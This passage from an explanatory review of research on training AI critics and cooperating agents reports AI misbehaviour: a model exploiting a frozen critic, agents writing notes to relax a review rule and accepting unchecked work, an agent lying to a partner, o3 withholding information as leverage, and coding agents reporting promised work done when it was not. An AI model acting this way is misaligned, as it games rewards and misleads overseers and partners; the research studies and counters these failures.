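| None | 45.74% | – | 75.66% | – | 63.39% | – |
| Fine-tuned on example reviews | 51.84% | 67.59% | 78.77% | 79.42% | 59.45% | 68.67% |
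| Refinement reward only | 53.86% | 71.42% | 81.35% | 83.44% | 64.96% | 71.66% |
| *Critique-RL* | 58.40% | 85.20% | 87.72% | 90.43% | 65.75% | 78.09% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is the author's improvement with a trained reviewer over having no reviewer. Compared with the reviewer trained on the refinement reward alone, the average gain is 3.9 points. Better verdicts help only as far as the author can use them. On AQuA, the verdicts improved by more than 6 points, but the author answered only two more of the 254 test questions correctly.

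The order of the stages mattered less than the verdict reward. With 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, training with the refinement reward alone led to 69.3% correct verdicts and 46.1% correct final answers. Adding the verdict reward from the start, without a separate first stage, raised these to 79.7% and 47.6%. The full two-stage method reached 82.8% and 48.6%. Comparisons with the refinement-only run are rough because it also used a different learning algorithm.

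Xi and colleagues also tested the reviewers with a perfect checker supplying the verdicts, so that the reviewers differed only in their comments. The reviewer trained in two stages still did best, so learning to judge answers seems to have improved its comments too. This makes sense if a reviewer has to find a mistake before it can explain it.

### Comments that break working code

CTRL (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*) trains reviewers of code. The same 32-billion-parameter coding model serves as the frozen author and as the starting point for the reviewer. Each review analyses the program, suggests changes and ends with a verdict. In the first stage of training, the model writes reviews with hints from running the program, such as the error message of a failed test, and the reviewer then learns to write the same reviews without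 the hints. In the second stage, the reviewer trains with GRPO and earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests.

On CodeContests, a set of 165 difficult programming problems, Xie and colleagues recorded how often a review led the author to repair a faulty program and how often it led the author to break a correct one, both as shares of all programs:

| Reviewer | Problems solved | Repaired | Broken |
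|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| After both stages, five rounds of review | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The first stage produced a reviewer that reported more real faults but also more false ones, and the two effects cancelled. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points, about 2.2 from breaking fewer correct programs and 1.2 from repairing more faulty ones, so false alarms had been the bigger problem. The number of problems solved rose from 13 to about 19 after one round of review and to about 27 after five.

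The verdicts hardly improved in the second stage. Xie and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over passing and failing programs. The score rose from 61.19% to 68.55% in the first stage, when the reviewer saw reviews based on real test results, but only to 69.10% in the second. The drop in broken programs therefore probably came more from better comments than from better verdicts. In *Critique-RL*, a reward based on the revision alone also did little to improve the reviewer's judgement.

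The reward also reflected only what the tests measured directly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.54% without review to 16.61% with the trained reviewer, although slightly more programs passed. Xie and colleagues attribute the extra timeouts to more comprehensive solutions that take longer to run.

### Feedback for one particular author

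A reviewer that trains with one coder may learn to write comments that only this coder can use. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, examined this for writing tasks, which have no tests to pass. They first kept the draft and the writer model the same and replaced the reviewer with a larger model. A judge model rated the larger reviewer's comments higher, but on average the writer followed them little better and its text improved little more. When they kept the comments the same and used a larger writer, it followed them more closely and its text improved more.

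In the repair team, a comment such as "this cache isn't safe when two requests arrive at once" may be enough for a strong coder, but a weaker one may also need to know which line to change. If the reviewer's reward depends only on how the comment reads, a comment that doesn't name the line could score just as well for both coders.

Kim and colleagues reward the reviewer for the whole exchange. A judge model reads the instruction, the draft, the comment and the revision. It scores whether the comment identifies a real weakness, whether the author followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the text still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reviewer's reward under GRPO. The author then trains on pairs of texts to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. The two updates alternate, so the reviewer can adjust as the author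 improves.

On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored by a model, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter author from 72.33 to 76.72. An 8-billion-parameter reviewer trained with this reward also led to better results than an untrained reviewer with 120 billion parameters.

The detailed reward is meant to prevent the reviewer from earning credit when the author improves its text for unrelated reasons. GRPO already removes much of this credit because all the comments in a group concern the same draft, and an author that would have improved it anyway will do so whichever comment it reads. The remaining credit is mostly noise, which a judge can reduce by checking whether the author followed the comment. But this check also rewards easy requests. For example, a comment that asks for a spelling correction is valid, the author will follow it, and the spelling will improve. Only the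 judge's assessment of importance keeps the reviewer from settling for such comments.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward for such tasks. The author writes five revisions of its text from the same comment, and the reviewer earns the share of revisions that a judge model prefers to the original. The paper compares this with training the reviewer towards comments that the judge preferred. With a 7-billion-parameter reviewer, a different judge, GPT-4, preferred the revised text 81.1% of the time under the first method and 72.3% under the second, compared with 70.8% before training. As with plans, a judge that only reads a comment is poor at predicting how much the comment will help. But neither reward includes a ground-truth check, so the author and reviewer could both learn to please the judge.

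Code reviews may depend less on which model wrote the code, because a bug needs fixing whichever model wrote it. CTRL's reviewer was trained with only one code-writing model, but it also helped GPT-4o, which solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems alone, 23.03% after one review and 25.45% after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained reviewer (33.39%) than with the untrained one (35.36%).

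### An author that trains against a frozen reviewer

Xi and colleagues froze the author and trained the reviewer, as did Xie and colleagues. Training the author against a frozen reviewer can fail much more severely. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) trains a small language model to solve Game24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four given numbers. The model starts with random noise and refines the whole answer at once. A critic in the older sense, a scoring head on a copy of the model, predicts from an unfinished answer whether the final one will be right. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the critic's score.

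The critic was good at the start, when its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual results. In the normal procedure, Han and colleagues kept retraining the scoring head on new answers that a program had checked, and accuracy rose from 44.0% to a peak of 58.2%. When they froze the critic, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%.

The critic's predictions gave no sign of the collapse. Its average score on the training puzzles rose from about 3 to over 80 while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. These scores are log-odds, so 3 already corresponds to a 95% chance of success. The model had found wrong answers that the critic rated as certain successes. Starting with a better critic didn't prevent this.

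This critic was a scoring head, not a reviewing agent, and the model could exploit it unusually quickly because training computed exactly which change to the answer would raise the score most. A coder trained with GRPO on a reviewer's verdicts has to find the reviewer's blind spots by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows what can happen if a coder trains long enough against a fixed reviewer, but not how soon. This slower search may also explain why a frozen tester was still a useful source of reward after 150 steps in the work on coders and testers.

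Continued learning prevented the collapse here because the critic learned from correct labels. If a reviewer keeps learning from a reward that the coder can influence, its errors may grow along with the coder's.

### When approving unseen work pays

Rewarding the reviewer directly for correct verdicts means its reward no longer depends on the coder's revision. But if the coder is usually right, the reviewer can usually give the correct verdict by accepting the work without looking at it.

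*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accepts or rejects its partner's work. The rules allow an agent to accept the work only after receiving the complete log of how its partner did it. In the restricted version, the agents exchange five rounds of messages of at most 200 characters, but a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters. Neither agent can send its complete log, so the rules require both to reject.

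After each episode, both agents receive the same reward, 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct:

R = 10 × (1 if A's verdict on B is correct) + 10 × (1 if B's verdict on A is correct)

Each agent then writes a private note, which it can read in later episodes. Both agents are the same model with the same weights, so they share one policy and one reward. The conflict is between the reward and the rule, since neither agent can gain at the other's expense.

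Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. Without the log, an agent's own verdict earns on average

Accept: 10p

Reject: 10(1 − p)

The other half of the reward depends on the partner's verdict, so it is the same whether the reviewer accepts or rejects. Accepting therefore earns more whenever p is above ½. The untrained model in the study gets 87% of its tasks right, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. If both agents follow the rule, they receive 2.6 points per episode out of a possible 20, compared with 17.4 if both ignore it.

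During the game, the agents learn to accept work without the raw log, with no change to their weights. None of them does so in the first episode. An agent that rejects its partner's work usually finds out afterwards that the work was correct. It then writes a note that relaxes the rule, such as "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and soon begins to accept. In the original study's published runs of one model, 98 of 100 agents wrote such a note before first accepting work without the log. Across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

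Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. This fits the earlier definition, but the agents don't need to strike a bargain, since each earns more by accepting regardless of what the other does. When the researchers paired an untrained agent with one trained to follow the rule, the untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained.

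### How large a penalty would have to be

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. Without the log, the average rewards are

Accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

Reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting earns more if the first is larger than the second. Moving all the terms with p to one side and all those with 1 − p to the other gives

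2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ)

Solving for λ, accepting without the log still pays as long as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, or about 11.4, so the penalty has to be more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. If the agents get better and p rises to 0.95, the penalty has to be more than 36 times the reward, and at 0.99 it has to be more than 196 times. As in the example of the strict reviewer, a reward that works with a weak coder can stop working as the coder improves.

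Part of this comes from punishing the agent for rejecting correct work. If rejecting always earned 0, the necessary penalty would be half as large, or about 5.7 at p = 0.87, but it would still grow without limit as p approaches 1. A very large penalty also makes training unstable, because rare mistakes then dominate the updates.

### Rewarding evidence

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend on whether the log arrived:

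| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, a reviewer earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, no matter how often its partner is right. If the log can be sent, rejecting everything is no longer the best policy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns +1.

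A simple program checks whether the log arrived. It removes the spaces, cuts the log into pieces of 50 characters, and looks for each piece in the partner's messages. At least 99% of the pieces must appear exactly. The agents can't alter this check. During training they still see the original game reward and the same discouraging feedback, and the new reward affects only the weight updates.

A ten-episode game contains hundreds of model calls but only 20 verdicts, so a single score for the whole run would be a crude signal. Suppose one agent's verdicts over three episodes without the log are as follows in four runs of the same tasks:

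| Run | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | Reject | Accept | −1 |
| 2 | Reject | Accept | Accept | −2 |
| 3 | Reject | Accept | Accept | −2 |
| 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0 |

The average total is −1.25, so run 1 is slightly better than average. Ordinary GRPO would give everything in run 1 an advantage of about +0.3, including the acceptance in episode 3 that broke the rule. PROVE compares each verdict only with the verdicts at the same point in the other runs. In episode 3 the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so the acceptance in run 1 gets an advantage of about −0.58 and the rejection in run 4 gets +1.73.

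The other calls also earn rewards. A message earns the average reward of both agents' verdicts in that episode, because it affects what both agents can check. A private note earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls in which an agent works on its own task earn +1 if the agent's answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

This last kind of credit, for the tasks, matters because the same weights do the work and the reviewing. Luo and colleagues trained a version without it and compared the two after four updates, in games of six episodes. Agents trained without it completed 80.8% of tasks correctly, down from 85.8% before training, and 25.0% of their episodes were collusive. Agents trained with it completed 86.7% correctly, and 8.3% of their episodes were collusive. Training only the reviewer made the worker worse, which is a risk whenever two roles share a policy.

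### What changed, and what didn't

Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes each. In the restricted version of the game, the number of collusive episodes fell from 65 of the 100 test episodes to one. The share of individual agents' verdicts that accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%.

Across both versions of the game, task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a moderate decline is still possible.

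The trained agents still learned from the feedback that their rejections had been wrong, but they acted on it less often. After such feedback, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and the trained one 32%. In the episode after writing such a note, the untrained model accepted without the log 72% of the time, and the trained one 9%. A trained agent also mostly kept to the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. At most 1.7% of episodes were collusive when the rule was reworded or the message limit was changed to 100 or 400 characters.

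The ten models in the original study colluded at rates between 14.0% and 85.0% on the same test sequences. Luo and colleagues correctly present their model's 1.0% as better than all of them, but only their model was trained on this game.

In the restricted version, agents that follow the rule reject all of the work, even though about 87% of it is correct. Under this rule, a repair team that could never send its test logs would ship nothing. The result shows that training can make agents follow a rule even when breaking it would earn more immediate reward. The value of the rule depends on how much harm an unchecked patch could do.

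When messages are long enough to carry the log, the improvement is much smaller. After training, 50.5% of verdicts accepted correct work on the basis of a complete log, up from 40.5%, but 33.0% still accepted work, correct or faulty, without one, down from 47.5%. In some of these cases, the partner had sent the whole log in a slightly different format that the check didn't recognise. With a more tolerant check, 21.0% of all verdicts still accepted work without the log, compared with 35.0% before training.

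An agent can also receive the log without reading it. Once the log arrives, the reward again depends only on whether the verdict is correct, so an agent that then accepts everything earns an average of 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74. The published rates imply that, when the log could be sent, the untrained agents rejected 8 of 26 faulty pieces of work and the trained agents rejected 13 of 28. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the trained agents still miss about half of the faults even when they could obtain the log.

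PROVE needs a rule that names the required evidence and a check that the agents can't tamper with. A repair team could satisfy both by requiring the reviewer to receive the complete, signed output of the visible tests before accepting a patch. A rule such as "accept only if the design is sound" would not work, because the reviewer would have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents in a single game, but the problem can involve far more agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other had acted together during an evaluation that July.

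## Do agents trained on their own rewards cooperate when they meet?

An agent trained on its own reward can fail with a new partner because training may have taught it to take advantage of others, or because it may be willing to cooperate but rely on conventions its partner doesn't share. A planner and a coder from different companies could run into either problem. Some of the evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning in the games described below, and the rest comes from models that were only prompted, whose results are weaker evidence about the effects of separate rewards.

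### Why each update favours defection

Suppose two coders work on the same program, and each earns reward for the bug reports it closes. After a change, a coder can tidy up the shared code (cooperate) or leave the mess for its partner (defect). With the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the first coder's rewards are:

| First coder | Partner tidies up | Partner leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
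| Tidies up | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves a mess | 5 | 1 |

If the partner tidies up with probability q, the coder earns 3q on average by tidying up and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by leaving a mess. Leaving a mess earns 1 + q more, so GRPO gives it the higher advantage on average, whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so both coders learn to leave a mess and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by tidying up. As in the earlier example with the shared token budget, the only Nash equilibrium is bad for both agents.

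A team reward equal to the sum of the two rewards would solve the problem. Tidying up raises the sum from 5 to 6 if the partner also tidies up, and from 2 to 5 if it doesn't. But agents that belong to different companies will rarely share a reward.

Repeating the game can also make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the coder's previous move. A coder that defects once and then cooperates again earns 5 and then 0, whereas steady cooperation earns 3 both times. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, steady cooperation earns more when 3 + 3γ > 5, or γ is above two-thirds. Defecting forever does better than steady cooperation only if γ is below one-half.

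Ordinary learners rarely find this solution. In 1996, Sandholm and Crites trained small neural networks on the repeated game, and the networks tended to defect. A new partner usually hasn't learned to retaliate, so defecting brings no later penalty, and once both agents defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues extended the problem to sequential social dilemmas, games in which agents learn cooperation and defection as patterns of behavior over many steps. In one game, agents collected apples and could temporarily remove a rival with a beam, which they learned to do more often when apples were scarce.

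### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary learner improves its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if the partner's weights θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA learner instead improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the update the partner is about to make to raise its own expected reward V₂, and η is the size of that step. The first coder can now account for how its behaviour affects what the partner learns. If it tidies up only after the partner has done so, the partner's next update makes the partner more likely to tidy up. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

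LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues developed for small networks, gets a similar effect by changing only the advantage. At step t, the coder's update uses

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over all earlier steps k

where A₁ is the coder's own advantage, A₂ the partner's, and β the weight of the added term.

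Suppose β and γ are both 1, and tidying up has an advantage of −1 for the coder and +3 for the partner. If the coder's earlier advantages add up to +2, tidying up gets −1 + 3 × 2 = +5 and becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, it gets −7 and becomes less likely. Leaving a mess has an advantage of +1 for the coder and −3 for the partner, so it gets −5 when the earlier advantages add up to +2 and +7 when they add up to −2. The coder therefore learns to help after things have gone well for it and to retaliate after they have gone badly.

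### Language models that learn to be greedy

Language models start with habits learned from people, so they might cooperate where small networks did not. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own result. The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the two moves relabelled A and B so that the models couldn't recall the right answer. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

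The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds communication. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many of the ten coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, its partner gets 100. Asking for all ten therefore earns the player with the losing hand 5 points and lowers its partner's score by 50. Each player wins the hand about half the time, so over many rounds two greedy players average 27.5 points each per round, and two cooperative players average 50.

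Plain training led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated some of the time at first, but ended up in mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other honestly which hand they held, but still asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, and another version with GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards, which is a team reward. These are the average results per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs:

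| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Team reward | Team reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Team reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

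Agents trained on the team reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but an unfamiliar greedy agent exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less together, and a pair of them reached 86% of the best possible joint result in the game with hats, books and balls. They lost little to greedy agents, but they took more than their share from unconditional cooperators.

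A partner that is still learning tests an agent harder than a fixed partner does. A new agent trained on its own reward against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit the larger model. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. When the frozen partner was instead an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

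Without the added term in the update (β set to zero), the agents became greedy in all three games. In the game of dividing hats, books and balls, training an agent against a store of its own earlier versions also helped by keeping it from becoming greedy. In Trust-and-Split, learning stalled unless the trainer compared games with the same random seed, meaning the same sequence of hands.

Even with all the method's parts included, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If both of those averaged 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six would have averaged about 46, so the 41.6 in the table may combine successes and failures rather than describe a typical pair. All three runs with a different model, Olmo3, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for that model. The method also needs the partner's advantages during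 training, so two companies would have to share these or each train against partners of its own. Anticipating a partner's learning also doesn't guarantee cooperation. ShapeLLM, another method from 2025, steered its partners into outcomes it could exploit.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents can also fail to help when they have nothing to gain by refusing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this by prompting eight models from 2025, without training them for the task. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each copy holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces without penalty, and can send them without penalty because the sender keeps its copy. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

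A simple program completes 204 tasks by requesting everything it needs, sending everything others request and submitting each task immediately. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17% of that total), while the smaller o3-mini completed 103 (50%), so a more capable model can do much worse than a less capable one from the same company. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and the result was 0.16. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to +0.8, so a fairly strong link in either direction remains possible.

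Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. In one version, the system sends all the necessary requests and the models decide whether to answer, so a low score should mean that they withhold information. In the other, the system answers every request truthfully and the models only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score should mean that they can't do the job.

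The researchers also tried three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol, which told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit immediately. The second was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's record of its own private thoughts. The table gives results as percentages of the program's score. The last three columns show each model's ordinary result adjusted by the reported changes.

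| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Protocol | Bonus | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% | 79% |

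The evidence of unwillingness to cooperate is strongest for o3. It did nearly perfectly when the system answered for it, and the bonus almost tripled its output. About 39% of its private notes also contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. Such notes may rationalise a decision rather than cause it, but they are consistent with o3's behaviour.

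The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests. If the agents were just unwilling to share, the ordinary result should have been low too. The automated requests may have overwhelmed them, in which case this version measures more than willingness to share.

The diagnoses also didn't reliably predict which remedy would help. The protocol helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did, although the model seemed able but unwilling to cooperate, which should have made the bonus the best remedy. The protocol tells agents to send information as well as how to request it, so it could address both inability and unwillingness. Hiding information helped most of the weaker models but made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate.

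A bonus for sending information, like the bonus for starting sub-agents, can reward activity that doesn't help. The system in this game limited this problem by ignoring duplicates, but some models still began to send information that nobody had asked for.

### Conventions that a stranger doesn't share

Agents that share a goal can still misunderstand each other if they were trained separately. Suppose a coder and a reviewer train together and learn to use the tag "v2" for patches that need a careful look. Another pair, from a separate training run, might use the same tag for patches that are ready to ship. Each pair works well together, but if the first coder were matched with the second reviewer, the reviewer might approve patches that needed a careful look.

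Training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partners it learned with, is called self-play. Cross-play pairs agents that come from different runs or different developers. If J is the team's score, the cross-play score of systems i and j averages over who takes which role:

J(i, j) = ½ [J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2)]

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well in cross-play the first time agents meet. Developers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on conventions for a particular game.

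A game called Cat & Dog reduces the difficulty to one decision. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob, who can't see it, has to guess which it is. A right guess earns both players 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or remove the wall for a penalty of 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. If both players take the light to mean the same animal, they earn 10 every time. If they disagree, every guess is wrong. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner.

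Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains agents to avoid such arbitrary choices. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping the two states of the light. During training, Other-Play applies a random symmetry φ to the partner's policy and maximises the average score:

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In Cat & Dog, the light then means the opposite of what Alice intends in half the games, so guessing from it earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average. Removing the wall still earns 5, so both players learn to rely on removing it. The method requires a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for a light with two states, but nobody can list every way two agents might read the same plan.

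Language models can read a description of a game and play it without any training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests prompted models in this way on Cat & Dog and other small games, in which players have to pass through a narrow tunnel, cross a fragile bridge or agree on a lever. Some agents choose each move as they play. Others write a program in advance that covers both roles. The table has the average rewards of these programs in Cat & Dog:

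| Model that wrote the program | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average of five models | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

A good score in self-play barely predicted the score in cross-play. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that worked well in self-play, but when two of them were paired, they usually gave the light opposite meanings. However, the results for programs written by the same model come from only three pairs per model.

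Newer models did not reliably do better. The study also asked agents that choose their own moves to play Alice, 100 times from each starting position, and counted how often they removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6 to 11% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. More reasoning raised the rate from 0 to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and from 26 to 49% for Grok 4.5. For two smaller models, more reasoning generally lowered the rate, because they more often made up a convention and assumed their partner would share it.

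### The pull of meaningful labels

The words used to describe a game can create focal points for strangers. In one card game, two conventions earn 10 each and a safe option earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because they all matched the letters to the numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels would have chosen the safe option and earned 8. Small networks trained from scratch have trouble using such clues.

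The same habit does harm when a different solution is best. In the original version of that card game, the unique best convention matches A with 2 and C with 1. Some programs followed the rewards and others followed alphabetical order, so the average score fell from 9.48 in self-play to 6.48 when different models played together. In another test, the agents could pick a lever worth slightly more than the rest or one marked with a big red arrow. Either choice works if both players make it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the more valuable lever.

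Ordering by label also depends on the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, but in German, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Translating Cat & Dog into German, or replacing the light's "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", changed how often several models took each action, even though the rewards stayed the same. Renaming a status tag could likewise change how a reviewer on the repair team reads it.

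The proposed remedy is a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, that all developers add to their agents' prompts. It tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or division of roles. This puts the idea behind Other-Play into words, so nobody has to list the symmetries. With this text, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 removed the wall in Cat & Dog and earned exactly 5, though each pairing played only five games. For the programs, the average score when different models were paired rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

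The remedy text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, players can work out a convention in the early rounds and then earn 10 in each later round. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both fell to 50 because they took the safe option every time. On the fragile bridge, the text kept Grok 4.1 Fast from causing collapses, but its agents more often got stuck waiting for each other. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, the text did not help.

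The study adds the text only to prompts and leaves training on it to future work, so its results don't show whether a language model could learn such caution from rewards and still form a convention when it has time to.

### Two coding agents on separate branches

Real software work combines several of these difficulties. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of prompted agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent has to add one feature to the same program. The agents work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. The two features are compatible, but their reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks. The benchmark then merges the two agents' patches, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features. This amounts to a team reward, although nobody trained the agents on it.

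Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Part of this difference comes from the setup, which never lets the paired agents see each other's code. Human programmers on separate branches would normally share their changes before the final merge. Both models date from 2025, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

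On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent also added a feature. A 68.6% success rate for two features corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so under this assumption larger groups also had more trouble coordinating.

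Messages reduced conflicts between the agents' patches but didn't make the pairs succeed significantly more often, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the patches conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues explain that agreeing on who edits which lines is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines but never discussed which values their functions should use, and the merged program failed.

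To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't keep a promise. For example, one promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the check wasn't in the merged code. In the remaining 26%, communication failed, such as when questions got no answer. Cemri and colleagues also identify misalignment between agents as a major category in their 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent system failures.

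Khatua and colleagues suspect that caution contributes to the most common failure. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's branch has to either act on its partner's unverified claims or ignore them. The reviewers that accepted each other's work without seeing the log had the opposite problem. The suggested remedies are similar and involve sending evidence that the partner can check. For example, a coding agent could paste the exact signature of its new function into the message instead of reporting that the function is finished.

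Agents in some successful pairs confirmed who would do what, divided a file by line numbers, or offered their partner a choice between two complete plans. This was rare, and Khatua and colleagues expect that training agents on joint success would reinforce it.
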